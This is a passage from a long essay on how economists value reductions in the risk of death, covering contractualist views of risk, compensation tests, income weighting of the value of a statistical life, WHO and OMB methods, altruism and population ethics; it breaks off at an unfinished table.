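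The drawback of Frick's approach is that it brings back Broome's puzzle. If a test shows which child the vaccine will kill, that child has terrible prospects and an overwhelming complaint, but there is no complaint if the result is in a sealed envelope. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. The philosopher Tomi Francis thinks that the ex ante view gives identified victims implausibly high priority, but that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

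*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends some priority for identified victims. Contractualists owe a justification to actual people. A known victim is certainly an actual person, but it may be uncertain whether anyone is in the position of a statistical victim. This is a reason to discount harms that may never happen to anybody, but it is much weaker in the tunnel case, where there will certainly be a victim and we just don't know who it will be.

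Ex ante views also need a rule for when to measure prospects. *Assessing risky social situations* reports an old objection to ex ante egalitarianism, that it seems to recommend endless coin tosses. If two people have equal claims to one prize, tossing a coin is fair. But once the coin has landed, their prospects are unequal, and another toss would make them equal again. Epstein and Segal replied in 1992 that decisions can depend on the past. On their view, society should compare prospects at the relevant time, and no further toss is needed once the coin has been tossed.

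### Looking back on a year of deaths

The natural relevant time for a project is when somebody decides on it. A total for a world without some class of deaths compares two worlds that nobody chose between, so the economist has to pick a date. Chang and colleagues compare death rates for whole age groups, so their estimate for reaching the frontier in 2019, 23% of annual income, is a value for people who know their age and where they live but not whether they are ill. If the comparison separated people with cancer from everyone else, the total would change, but the trapped-miner example doesn't let us predict with confidence whether it would rise or fall.

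In the one-year model used earlier, 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would together pay 159 annual incomes to remove it. By the end of the year, one of them has died. If everyone had known who it would be, that person would have paid at most a year's income, because the model has no savings, and the other 9,999 would have paid nothing. Total willingness to pay falls from 159 incomes to at most one. The total compensation they would require to go without the protection rises from 161 incomes to more than any finite sum.

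The world total falls in the same way. Suppose the 40 million people whose deaths in 2019 were avoidable could be identified in hindsight, and that each had an average income and would have given up all of it. Together they would have paid about 0.5% of world income. Nearly all of the 23% is what people who survived the year would pay, so it doesn't measure what these 40 million people lost.

Death records do not show whose deaths came early, so the victims cannot be identified even in hindsight. Broome in 1978 would not have accepted this as a defence of the ex ante total, because he thought it hardly mattered whether anyone could find out who the victims were. By his standard, that total is worthless as a measure of what happened, and the correct figure in compensation is infinite, which is no use for comparing one year with another.

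Knowing who the victims are causes less trouble for a utilitarian who wants to infer lost wellbeing from the money total. In a population of billions, the number of deaths will be very close to the number expected, so the loss of wellbeing looks about the same at the start of the year as at the end, when the victims are known. The money total still needs weights before it can measure that loss, and differences in wealth make the weights harder to choose.

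People who judge by outcomes with a concern for the worst off, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do, need to know who died and how good their lives had been. A child's death and a 90-year-old's are very different outcomes, but a single sum of payments doesn't distinguish them. Even if everyone would have agreed to the prices in advance, people who hold this view refuse to rely on that agreement.

Frick's view implies that if officials could have removed the hazard from the group of 10,000 at little cost and did not, all 10,000 people had a complaint, and the 9,999 who survived still have one. On an ex post view, the complaint belongs to the one who died.

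## Adding up money from rich and poor people

Someone who judges a policy by people's prospects still has to add together payments from people with very different incomes. Suppose one person earns $80,000 a year and another earns $8,000, and each has a VSL of 150 times income, or $12 million and $1.2 million. A programme that cuts both people's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 counts as a benefit of $1,200 for the first person and $120 for the second. Each would give up 1.5% of a year's income for it, so the gap between the payments is not evidence that the poorer person cares less about living.

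The payments differ because a dollar matters more to the poorer person. Economists call the good that one more dollar does someone the marginal utility of money. If person i has income y_i and would pay a small amount m_i for a change, that person's gain in wellbeing is m_i multiplied by u′(y_i), and the gain for everybody together is

Σ m_i·u′(y_i)

The unweighted sum of payments, Σ m_i, is a reliable guide to this quantity only if u′ is the same for everyone. If u′ is inversely proportional to income, a dollar does the poorer person ten times as much good. Weighting the richer person's dollars by 1 and the poorer person's by 10 makes the two benefits equal, at $1,200 each.

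An unweighted sum of payments still implicitly weights people's wellbeing. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2014) note in *The social value of mortality risk reduction* that, for small changes, this sum is equivalent to a sum of utilities in which each person's utility has a weight of 1/u′. In the example, the unweighted total counts the richer person's wellbeing ten times as heavily as the poorer person's.

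### The compensation test

Economists who add up unweighted payments usually defend the practice with the compensation test. For example, a plan might move an incinerator from a rich district to a poor one, lowering the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people with $80,000 and raising it by 5 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people with $8,000. The rich residents would together pay about $12 million for the move, and the poor residents would together accept a little over $6 million. If each rich resident gave $900 to a poor one, everybody would prefer the move, so the plan passes the test even if nobody actually pays the $900. Without those payments, the plan would avert one expected death among the rich residents and cause five among the poor residents, who would receive nothing for the added risk.

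Nicholas Kaldor proposed the test in 1939, and John Hicks endorsed it the same year. Economists could apply it without comparing different people's wellbeing, and more and more of them distrusted such comparisons. Broome points out that neither man gave any argument that a change is an improvement if it passes the test, and that neither claimed every improvement must pass it.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose that in state A, a baker has two loaves and a fisher has one fish. In state B, the baker has one loaf and the fisher has two fish. Both would rather have one of each food than two of the same.

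- Moving from A to B, the fisher gains a fish and the baker loses a loaf. The fisher could give the baker most of the second fish. The baker would then be better off than with two loaves, and the fisher would still have more than one fish. The move passes.
- Moving from B back to A, the baker gains a loaf and the fisher loses a fish. The baker could give the fisher most of the second loaf, and again both would be better off. This move passes too.

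Each state is therefore an improvement on the other. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. This amounts to combining two tests that Glick and Lozada (2021) distinguish in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*. A change passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could compensate the losers, and it fails Hicks's test if the losers could pay the gainers to give it up. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that the double test can still produce a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The incinerator also still passes the double test, because the poor residents could not afford to pay the rich ones to take it back.

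For large risks, the test is more likely to fail in both directions. In the one-year model used earlier, a person with $60,000 would pay up to about $48,000 to escape a 1 in 100 risk of death, but would need about $239,000 to accept one. Suppose a factory owner makes $100,000 from the hazard. The person cannot pay the owner enough to remove an existing hazard, and the owner cannot pay the person enough to accept a new one. The test therefore favours whichever situation already exists, which makes it awkward for comparing the actual world with a safer one.

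### Summed payments are a different test

In practice, benefit-cost analysts add up compensating variations and approve a change if the sum is positive, instead of applying the compensation test. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that the two procedures can disagree, because analysts calculate the payments at fixed prices, but making the payments would change those prices.

Suppose two people share an economy with 100 units each of goods X and Y. The first always spends three-quarters of their income on X and the rest on Y, and the second does the reverse. They start with equal incomes and trade freely. A reform then gives the first person three times the second's income. Demand for X rises, and its price in terms of Y goes up by two-thirds. At the new prices, the winner would pay 53 units of Y to keep the reform and the loser would need 47 in compensation, an apparent gain of 6. But the economy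 contains the same goods as before, and trade had already allocated them efficiently, so no redistribution could make both people better off than before the reform. The apparent gain arises because, at the new prices, each person could regain their old level of wellbeing by buying more Y, which is now relatively cheaper. If both did this, prices would change again.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) give the general relation between the sum and the compensation test in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*. Where governments can transfer money without side effects, every change that passes the test has a positive sum, but some changes with a positive sum fail it. Kaldor and Hicks had claimed only that passing the test was sufficient for an improvement. So even if they were right, a positive sum would be neither necessary nor sufficient for an improvement.

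Boadway's result matters more for larger changes. A rule that lowers the average risk of death by 1 in 78,000 will hardly affect prices, so the result is a technicality there. But a world without tens of millions of deaths a year would have different prices for labour, housing and much else. In both cases the incinerator is the more serious objection, because it applies wherever there is a rich district and a poor one, even if prices don't change.

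### Why some economists still use unweighted sums

Adler and colleagues avoid these contradictions by ranking policies on the sum of equivalent variations, all measured from one fixed starting point. Each policy then gets a single number, so the ranking can't form a cycle. But this method doesn't justify counting one person's dollar the same as another's.

In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott look at a whole portfolio of projects instead of one at a time. They argue that a government that consistently adopts every project with positive net benefits will probably make everyone better off, because someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new sewer.

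This is plausible for projects whose winners and losers vary roughly at random. It is much less plausible for safety if analysts price each person's risk at that person's own willingness to pay. Suppose every possible project costs $500 per person and lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and that every project passes among people with $80,000 but fails among people with $8,000. If general taxes fund the projects, the poorer group helps pay for every one and never benefits.

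The unweighted sum is most defensible when people pay for their own safety. Someone with $8,000 who would pay at most $120 for the risk reduction is worse off if the government charges them $500 for it. If the analyst weights the benefit up to $1,200 but doesn't weight the $500, the policy appears to help that person even though it harms them.

### The 1995 dispute over lives in poor countries

These questions caused a diplomatic dispute in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research and submits its reports to governments for approval, published a two-page box suggesting that, as a first approximation, each country's value of a statistical life (VSL) is proportional to its income. Governments of a group of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian lives. After months of argument, the panel amended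 its summary for policymakers but left the box unchanged.

Broome thinks the box shows carelessness more than callousness. David Pearce, the economist responsible, said afterwards that the authors had reported values from actual studies in different countries. "Value" can mean an amount of money or an amount of good, and readers took the box to say that saving an Indian does less good than saving an American. The authors had mentioned that weights inversely related to income would make the weighted values equal across countries. But they gave injustice and responsibility for climate change as the reasons for weighting, and never mentioned that money does more good for the poor.

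The panel's later reports mostly avoided the subject. The 2001 report recommended one money value for every country. The 2014 report suggested giving a quality-adjusted life year the same value everywhere, and recommended weighting money measures of benefits and harms. Broome finds no mention of the value of life in the 2022 report. He believes the dispute is one reason economics has lost authority in climate negotiations, where governments now work from temperature targets and carbon budgets.

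He is harsher about EPA. The agency's 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases also assumes that willingness to pay is proportional to national income, and deaths make up more than half of the damage. EPA then adds the national figures without weights, so one Swiss life counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The agency says its figures describe what people would pay, not what their lives are worth. That is a fair description of each country's figure, but it is hard to maintain once the agency has added the figures and used the total to decide how much harm an American policy does to the world.

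### The World Health Organization's 2026 method

The interim method from the World Health Organization project gives poor countries low values for the same reason. Pega and colleagues start from an American VSL of $13,429,139 and an American income per head of $85,980, both in international dollars. They scale the VSL to other countries' incomes with the formula that Verguet and colleagues use, setting the income elasticity at 1. A country with a tenth of American income therefore gets a tenth of the American VSL, or $1.34 million. With an elasticity of 1.2, it would get $0.85 million.

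Their sensitivity analysis uses an income elasticity of 1.5 for low-income countries, 1.2 for middle-income countries and 1 for high-income ones, on the reasoning that people close to subsistence can spare a smaller share of their income for safety. For low-income countries, this change alone cuts the average VSL from $360,000 to about $60,000. There is too little evidence to tell which figure is closer to the true value. Pega and colleagues count only 17 studies from low- and lower-middle-income countries, covering 13 countries and about 22,000 people.

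They also average the national values, giving each country a weight equal to its share of population. An analyst who multiplies the world average of $3.76 million by the number of deaths in the world will get the wrong total if deaths are more common in some countries than others. With V_C and D_C for the VSL and deaths in each country, V for the world average and D for all deaths,

Σ V_C·D_C = V·D + Σ (V_C − V)·D_C

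The last term is negative when deaths fall mostly in countries whose VSL is below average. The table shows a made-up programme that prevents a million expected deaths, nine-tenths of them in the two poorer groups of countries.

| Countries | Deaths averted | VSL, elasticity 1 ($ million) | Value ($ billion) | VSL, higher elasticities ($ million) | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 400,000 | 0.36 | 144 | 0.06 | 24 |
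| Lower-middle-income | 500,000 | 1.55 | 775 | 1.02 | 510 |
| Upper-middle-income | 90,000 | 3.82 | 344 | 2.99 | 269 |
| High-income | 10,000 | 10.29 | 103 | 10.29 | 103 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,366 | | 906 |

Using the world average would give $3,760 billion, nearly three times the first total and over four times the second. For a disease that mostly kills people in rich countries, using it would make the total too low.

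The smaller totals are closer to what the people concerned would pay. The larger one treats every death alike, which many readers will prefer, but it is not a sum of what people would pay. An analyst who uses it has weighted the deaths without saying so. Pega and colleagues warn that their values are lower for people with lower incomes, within and between countries, so analysts must also show how benefits and costs are distributed between richer and poorer groups. They add that nobody should cite the interim method as the organization's recommended one.

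### One value for a whole country

Governments avoid the embarrassment within their own borders by using a single VSL. If half of a country's people had incomes of $80,000 and half had incomes of $8,000, the average VSL would be $6.6 million, and the 1 in 10,000 risk reduction would count as $660 for everyone. This multiplies the poorer person's willingness to pay by 5.5 and the richer person's by 0.55. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) acknowledged in 2023 that agencies had long weighted by income in this way. So EPA, which officially relies on the compensation test, departs from it whenever it values American lives equally.

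The weights apply only to mortality, which causes waste. A safety measure that costs each beneficiary $300 passes for the poorer group because $660 is more than $300, even though these people would pay only $120 for it. A measure that costs $900 each fails for the richer group, even though they would pay $1,200. Adler and colleagues mention a real case similar to the second, in which US officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, a group with above-average incomes that would have borne the costs as well as received the benefits.

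Kip Viscusi nevertheless defends the single value. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* (2024), he writes that when public money pays for safety, society does not value people's risks according to their incomes. This is convincing for a programme funded by general taxation, but less so for a rule that the people it protects pay for through fares or water bills.

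### Distributional weights

A consistent analyst would apply the same weight to everything a person gains or loses. In November 2023 OMB gave agencies a formula for doing so in its guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4:

weight = (income of the group / median income)^(−ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which the marginal utility of money falls when income rises by 1%. OMB set it at 1.4. Using a median household income of $75,000, Viscusi calculates weights of 4.7 for an income of $25,000, 0.25 for $200,000 and 0.03 for $1 million.

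The size of a weighted total depends on whose dollars the analyst chooses to give a weight of 1. In the made-up programme, weights that make every death count equally give a total of $13.4 trillion if that person is an average American, and $0.36 trillion if it is an average person in a low-income country. Either figure is correct, provided the analyst expresses the costs in the same dollars.

Viscusi's main objection is that weights are an inefficient way to help poor people. Suppose a household with a $25,000 income has a house worth $25,000. With OMB's weights, saving the house from a flood counts as a $116,400 benefit, so the government could spend up to that amount on protecting it. If the government gave the household $70,700 in cash instead, the household could replace the house and have $45,700 left over, and taxpayers would also save $45,700.

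The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is relevant only if the government would give the household the cash. Otherwise, the choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing, and the weights correctly show that the loss matters more to this household than $25,000 would to a typical one. The objection is also weaker for deaths, since nobody can buy a replacement life.

Mortality adds a problem because the VSL itself varies with income. If its income elasticity is η, a person's weighted VSL is proportional to income raised to the power η − ε. The table shows the weighted value of a risk reduction for the person with $8,000 divided by its weighted value for the person with $80,000.

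| Income elasticity of the VSL (η) | No weights | ε = 1 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

OMB told agencies to keep their single value of a statistical life (VSL) and not to weight it again for income, reasoning that the income elasticity of the VSL (η) equals the elasticity of marginal utility (ε). Viscusi replies that most wage studies put η between about 0.5 and 0.7. He concludes that either OMB's weights fall too steeply as income rises or OMB should have weighted mortality as well.

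Theory gives OMB some support. In the one-year model, if survival is almost certain and money is worthless after death, the VSL is u(y)/u′(y), and its elasticity is

η = ε + y/VSL

With a VSL of 150 times income, the last term is 1/150. So if everyone has the same utility function, the two elasticities are almost identical, and 0.6 and 1.4 cannot both be right. In that case, Viscusi's evidence is a reason to doubt the 1.4, for which he could find no adequate documentation. Alternatively, people's utility functions may differ, which would undermine any formula that depends on income alone.

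All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights, and most of the nine peer reviewers of the draft thought its changes to distributional analysis ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). OMB still kept the weights in the final version, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. They lasted little more than a year, until the White House order of 31 January 2025 reinstated the 2003 guidance and removed the formula with the rest of the 2023 revisions, which the Center for Progressive Reform describes as gone.

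American agencies are thus back to weighting only deaths, and only implicitly. Debate over weighting continues outside the agencies. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, examine the modelling and data problems that any future version would have to solve, while Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weighting is already workable.

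### Social welfare functions

Another approach starts from wellbeing and brings in money only at the end. A social welfare function ranks outcomes by combining everyone's wellbeing. Adler and colleagues work out what several such functions imply for a small reduction in one person's risk of death. As before, a person with wealth w has utility u(w) if alive and v(w) if dead, and U is their expected utility.

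A utilitarian function adds up expected utilities, so a unit of risk reduction is worth u(w) − v(w). A prioritarian function gives extra weight to people who are badly off by applying a function g that rises ever more slowly as utility increases. The ex post version applies g to each person's realized utility, which makes the risk reduction worth g(u(w)) − g(v(w)). The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected utility U, which makes it worth g′(U)·[u(w) − v(w)].

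The table compares these values with the VSL, assuming that money is worthless after death. The first two columns of figures show the value for someone with $80,000 divided by the value for someone with $8,000 who faces the same risk. The first uses u(w) = w^(1/150), which gives a VSL of about 150 times income, and the second uses a square root. The last column shows the value for someone with an even chance of survival divided by the value for someone with a 99% chance and the same wealth.

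| Rule | Rich against poor, VSL of 150 times income | Rich against poor, square root | High risk against low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted money (VSL) | 10 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Utilitarian | 1.02 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian, g a square root | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, g a logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |

Adding up unweighted money therefore strongly favours the rich, but not every method based on people's wellbeing does. If g bends more sharply than a logarithm, the ex ante prioritarian function values the poorer person's safety more. In the first column, people at both incomes pay at a rate of 150 times income. If they would really pay that much, nearly all of their wellbeing comes from being alive, and all three welfare functions value the safety of rich and poor almost equally. The choice among the three functions then matters much less than the choice between using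 any of them and adding up dollars.

Adler and colleagues also consider functions that transform the sum of people's utilities, which make the value of saving one person depend on who else dies. In their example, Joe, Jane and Sally each have a utility of 10 if alive and 5 if dead, and social welfare is the logarithm of the sum. Joe faces a one in four chance of a disaster that will kill him. If the disaster would also kill Jane and Sally, removing Joe's risk is worth 0.25 × (ln 20 − ln 15), or about 0.072. If they would survive it, removing the same risk is worth 0.25 × (ln 30 − ln 25), or about 0.046. A government that especially wants to avoid catastrophes might welcome this, but it could no longer put a price on Joe's risk without knowing everyone else's.

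The main difficulty is specifying u and g. As Viscusi points out, choices between gambles reveal a person's utility function except for its scale and zero point. Doubling all of one person's utilities would change none of that person's choices, but it would double that person's claim on the government. Prioritarian functions also require a choice of zero point, because it affects their results. For instance, if g is a logarithm and the dead have a utility of zero, the ex post version breaks down, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

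### A healthy year as the common measure

Broome proposes to fix the scale by finding something that does everyone the same amount of good. Life itself won't do, because a longer life is better than a shorter one, and neither will a year of life, because a year in good health is better than a year in poor health. He settles on the healthy life year as a reasonable approximation. The weights then follow from what people would pay for one:

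1. Take a country with good evidence and divide its VSL by the number of healthy years that its people can expect on average, discounted at the rate at which they discount their own future.
2. Estimate the money value of a healthy year in other countries from their incomes, using an income elasticity.
3. Choose weights that make the value of a healthy year equal everywhere, and apply them to all other goods and costs too.

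If the people with $80,000 and $8,000 each have 20 discounted healthy years ahead, a healthy year is worth $600,000 to the first and $60,000 to the second. The poorer person's weight is 10, so the risk reduction counts as $1,200 for both, and a $50 rise in the poorer person's food bill counts as $500. Broome expresses the weights between countries as exchange rates. With an elasticity of 1, converting incomes at these rates would make income per head equal in every country, which shows how far they are from ordinary exchange rates.

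He thinks 1.4 is a reasonable elasticity for international comparisons. For a tenfold difference in income, that would raise the weight on the poorer household's money from 10 to 25. Its food bill would then count two and a half times as much, but the weighted value of a healthy year would stay the same, because the method makes it equal for rich and poor by design. Under Broome's proposal, uncertainty about the elasticity therefore affects the value of everything weighed against preventing deaths, but not the value of preventing them.

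Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that the proposal is unfair to people with short lives, because having less time to live makes all their other losses count for less. If the poorer person has only 16 healthy years ahead but the same VSL of $1.2 million, a healthy year is worth $75,000 to that person, the weight falls from 10 to 8, and the $50 rise in the food bill counts as $400 instead of $500.

Broome replies that a shorter life is less good than a longer one, so the valuation accurately reflects an unfairness in the world. He says rich countries should correct that unfairness by redistributing money, beyond what the weights recommend. His reply holds if a healthy year does everyone equal good, which he doubts. He cites evidence that people in richer countries report being happier, which suggests that their healthy years may be somewhat better, though by far less than in proportion to income.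 He claims only that valuing everyone's healthy years equally is a much better approximation than valuing everyone's dollars equally, which is hard to dispute when incomes differ tenfold.

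## Costs and other people in the world without the deaths

Even with distributional weights, the sum of what people would pay for their own safety is a gross benefit. It leaves out the cost of preventing the deaths and most of the effects the survivors would have on everyone else. The programme that was worth $10 million to 10,000 people would be worth funding at $6 million but not at $12 million.

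### The cost of prevention

Murphy and Topel subtract costs from one of their totals. They value the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 at $95.3 trillion. Over the same years, the present value of current and future medical spending rose by $34.7 trillion, which leaves a net gain of $60.6 trillion. Most of that gain came in the 1970s, when extra spending equaled only 17% of the value of longer lives, compared with 61% in the 1980s and 49% in the 1990s. For women in the 1990s, spending grew by more than the value of the added years at every age except birth.

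The comparison is rough because it counts all growth in medical spending, including spending that made people more comfortable without lengthening their lives, and leaves out what the country paid for cleaner air and water. It also leaves out what people gave up. Suppose middle-aged men lived longer only because they learned that smoking was dangerous and cut down. The enjoyment they lost would range from almost nothing, for a cigarette barely worth smoking, to nearly the whole value of the health gain, for one barely worth giving up. On average the loss is about half the gain, so the net benefit is only half the value calculated from the fall in death rates.

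Murphy and Topel deduct no costs when they value future progress, and they warn readers about this. The federal government spent about $28 billion on health research in 2005. If that spending continued forever, its present value would be roughly $1 trillion, about what they think a 1% fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease would be worth. But research that finds a treatment may still not be worthwhile if the treatment is expensive to provide.

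Verguet and colleagues leave out both costs and political obstacles. They treat the frontier as an upper bound and do not claim that every country must aim for it. They add that poorer countries might have to give up more to reach it. Governments in low-income countries spent about 1% of GDP on health in 2020, compared with 9% in high-income countries.

Nobody can yet cost the measures that would bring a whole country to the frontier, because nobody has a list of them. Chang and colleagues call costing "a relatively straightforward accounting exercise", which may be true of a vaccination campaign. They believe that every country could reach the frontier with enough money, political will, good policy and new technology. But their scenario of fast progress closes only half of the gap in life expectancy by 2050, even though it assumes that every country keeps up the pace of the fastest tenth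 of improvements between 2000 and 2019.

### What a death does to other people

The simplest model of willingness to pay, as Linnerooth describes it, concerns a "lone bachelor" with no family or friends who care whether he survives. *The social disvalue of premature deaths* (Greaves, 2014) lists what this model leaves out. Greaves separates the effects of a person's absence, which would be the same if the person had never been born, from the effects of losing someone who was already there.

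| Effect of a death | Who feels it | Same if the person had never been born? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the rest of the person's life | The person who dies | Yes |
| Loss of the work the person would have done | Society | Yes |
| Food, water, space and other resources left for others (a benefit) | Everyone else | Yes |
| Grief | Family | No |
| Upset plans, such as a home that the family can no longer afford | Family | No |
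| Loss of a relationship | Partner | No |
| Fear, and activities given up because of it | Other people | No |
| Cost of finding and training a replacement | Employer | No |

The loss of a relationship belongs in the lower half because a partner who had never met the person who died would probably have found someone else. Greaves also lists the pain of dying, though a person could suffer the same pain and recover.

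Many workers have families. Greaves thinks that people asked about their own safety probably consider their family's grief and finances as well as their own survival. If so, the VSL already includes part of what the family would lose, and adding the family's own payments would count that part twice. Linnerooth mentions a similar defence of leaving relatives out, and considers a person's interest in his own protection "probably the dominant factor". Neither argument covers strangers, who may also be willing to pay.

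### Paying for other people's safety

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, respondents would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country. Adding these payments for other people's safety to the usual payments for one's own would make the total much larger.

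Bergstrom uses a story about two friends to explain why that could be a mistake. Alice and Bob can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month, with a study only Alice would use and a lounge only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other's, because each likes the other to be happy. These amounts add up to $300, so the flat seems worth taking. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Both are worse off, and each is also sorry that the other is worse off. The $300 includes each friend's pleasure in the other's room but not their regret about the other's rent.

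Bergstrom showed in 1982 that if people care about others' overall wellbeing, like the pure altruists mentioned earlier, the conditions for an optimal amount of safety are the same as if everyone were selfish, a result Jones-Lee called "rather arresting". In that case, analysts should add up only what people would pay for their own safety.

It does not hold if people care about others' safety but not about their money. Suppose a safety programme costs each of 10,000 people $1,500. Each would pay $1,000 for their own safety and $600 for everyone else's. If they care about one another's overall wellbeing, the programme fails for the same reason as the flat. If they care only about one another's safety, each gets something worth $1,600 for $1,500, and nobody minds what the others pay. Everyone gains, so the $600 should count. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*,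 proves that, for a utilitarian, payments for others' safety should count in full only if people's concern for others is entirely about their safety.

Concern for others can also lower the value of safety. Suppose people care about how much money others have but not about others' safety. A programme costs each person $950 and gives each person safety worth $1,000 to them. If each person minds the others' payments as much as losing another $95 of their own, the programme makes everybody worse off. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extends the analysis to a wider range of attitudes. According to *Estimating An Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Jones-Lee's result is a multiplier for the VSL that depends on how much of their own money people would give up for others' survival and for others' wealth.

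So the right adjustment depends on people's attitudes. *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* estimates Jones-Lee's multiplier and concludes that the usual VSLs are too low by a factor of two to three. Finkel and Johnson (2018) asked people directly about large programmes for the whole of society and found a mean value per life between $5.5 million and $31.5 million, depending on how they treated extreme answers. These answers may include the same double counting as the $300 for the flat, because respondents can express concern for others without showing which kind of concern it is. Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay if everyone else had to pay too.

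When people care about one another's overall wellbeing, a project whose cost is covered by selfish payments alone could make everyone better off if the costs were divided suitably, but so could some projects that fail this test. For example, a rich woman might gladly pay $1,000 to give a poor friend a safety device worth only $800 to the friend. A cash gift of $1,000 would be better still, so the example supports giving cash. Bergstrom therefore considers situations in which no further gifts would make everyone better off. In those situations, under standard assumptions, if even a small increase in safety costs more than people would pay for their own safety, no increase of any size can make everyone better off.

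A large project can fail a test that counts only selfish payments even when it could benefit everyone. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, likewise finds that the selfish test may reject good projects, because the value of public goods and the distribution of income can depend on each other. Bergstrom's result is therefore more reliable for a small project, such as a new crash barrier, than for a change as large as preventing 40 million deaths.

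### Small effects on everyone

Altruistic payments reflect what people feel about a death, but Greaves's main concern is an effect that nobody would notice, the extra resources that everyone else has when one person dies. If someone loses 40 good years by dying, a gain worth 0.16 seconds of good life to each of eight billion other people would offset the loss.

Many people think the world has too many people and that fewer births would be better, but they also think early deaths are very bad. She argues that if an extra person's use of resources does harm that outweighs the good that person enjoys, it is hard to see why keeping an existing person alive should be so valuable.

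Greaves assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Suppose the population is at its optimum, so that on average the world would have been neither better nor worse without any one member. An average life is good for the person living it, so it must make everyone else worse off overall by the same amount. If the same balance holds for the years that a death cuts off, the person's loss and the others' gain cancel, leaving the harm in the lower half of the table, such as grief and disruption. In an overpopulated world, the others' gain would be larger than the person's loss.

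She concludes that the social cost of an early death is probably much lower than the usual figures, unless the world is underpopulated. She does not claim to know whether it is, and she offers no figure of her own.

A rough calculation suggests that the population may well not be at its optimum size. If a year of life is worth $250,000 to the person living it, as in the earlier examples, then at the optimum that person would have to cost others $250,000 a year. Someone who earns $62,500 and spends it all does about as much for others by working as they take from others by buying things. The cost would therefore have to come from harms that nobody pays for, such as pollution and crowding, and these would have to be four times the person's income. Harm to very poor people or to future generations might be that large once it is properly weighted, but this needs evidence. Greaves notes that a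 world that seems overpopulated is often underpopulated by total utilitarian standards, which count the good in the lives that people would prevent.

The step from whole lives to remaining years is also doubtful. Other people have paid for a 20-year-old's schooling and have had little work in return, so they will probably benefit more from the years still to come than from the life as a whole. They may benefit less from a retired person's remaining years than from that person's whole life. Greaves uses a similar point to explain why a death at 15 may be worse than a newborn's, although the newborn loses more years. So even at the optimum, the effects on others may not cancel the loss from a particular death.

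Another reply is to replace total utilitarianism with critical-level utilitarianism, on which adding a person improves the world only if the person's lifetime wellbeing is above some positive level. At the optimum, an early death is then worse than the grief and disruption alone, by an amount equal to that level. Greaves answers that the level cannot be very high. If it were, a world with enough people whose lives are good but below the level would be worse than a world full of people in agony.

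The reply that would best defend the usual figures is that an existing person's wellbeing counts but a new person's does not count at all. On this view, an extra birth could be bad because of the resources it uses, and an early death could still be terrible.

### People who would not otherwise exist

That view also explains how economists treat descendants. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, points out that some of the people saved by safer roads will have children, who will have children in turn. Economists regularly value road safety, but he knows of none who has included these descendants' wellbeing.

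Suppose a policy saves 1,000 people aged 20, who each live another 60 years, gaining 60,000 years of life in total. If they add 1,000 people to each later generation, the first ten generations of descendants will live 800,000 years. Broome thinks such effects continue forever, since he sees nothing in human demography that would reverse them. The effects would fade if birth rates stayed low, but even if each generation of descendants were three-quarters the size of the one before, 3,000 extra people would be born and would live 240,000 years in total.

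Most of the 40 million avoidable deaths are of older adults, who will have no more children, so the descendants come from a minority of the people saved. These younger survivors also change who is born, because some of them will have children with people who would otherwise have had children with someone else. Murphy and Topel include future generations, who receive about a third of their $95.3 trillion total. But they take the number of births from official projections and value longer lives for those people, without considering whether lower mortality changes how many people will be born.

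Leaving this question out makes sense if adding people is neither good nor bad. Broome calls this view the intuition of neutrality and finds it attractive. The philosopher Jan Narveson described it as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The intuition covers lives ranging from fairly poor to very good. Broome argues that no such range can exist in the form economists need.

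At most one level of wellbeing can be neutral, if "neutral" means that a world with an extra person at that level is exactly as good as a world without that person. Suppose every level from 30 to 90 were neutral. A world with an extra woman at 70 would then be as good as a world without her, and so would a world with the same woman at 40. The two worlds that contain her would therefore be equally good. But the world where she is at 70 is better, because she is better off and nobody else is affected.

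"Neutral" could instead mean neither better nor worse, without being equal, as when two careers are too different to rank. This avoids the contradiction but has a strange result:

| World | Man's wellbeing | Woman's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
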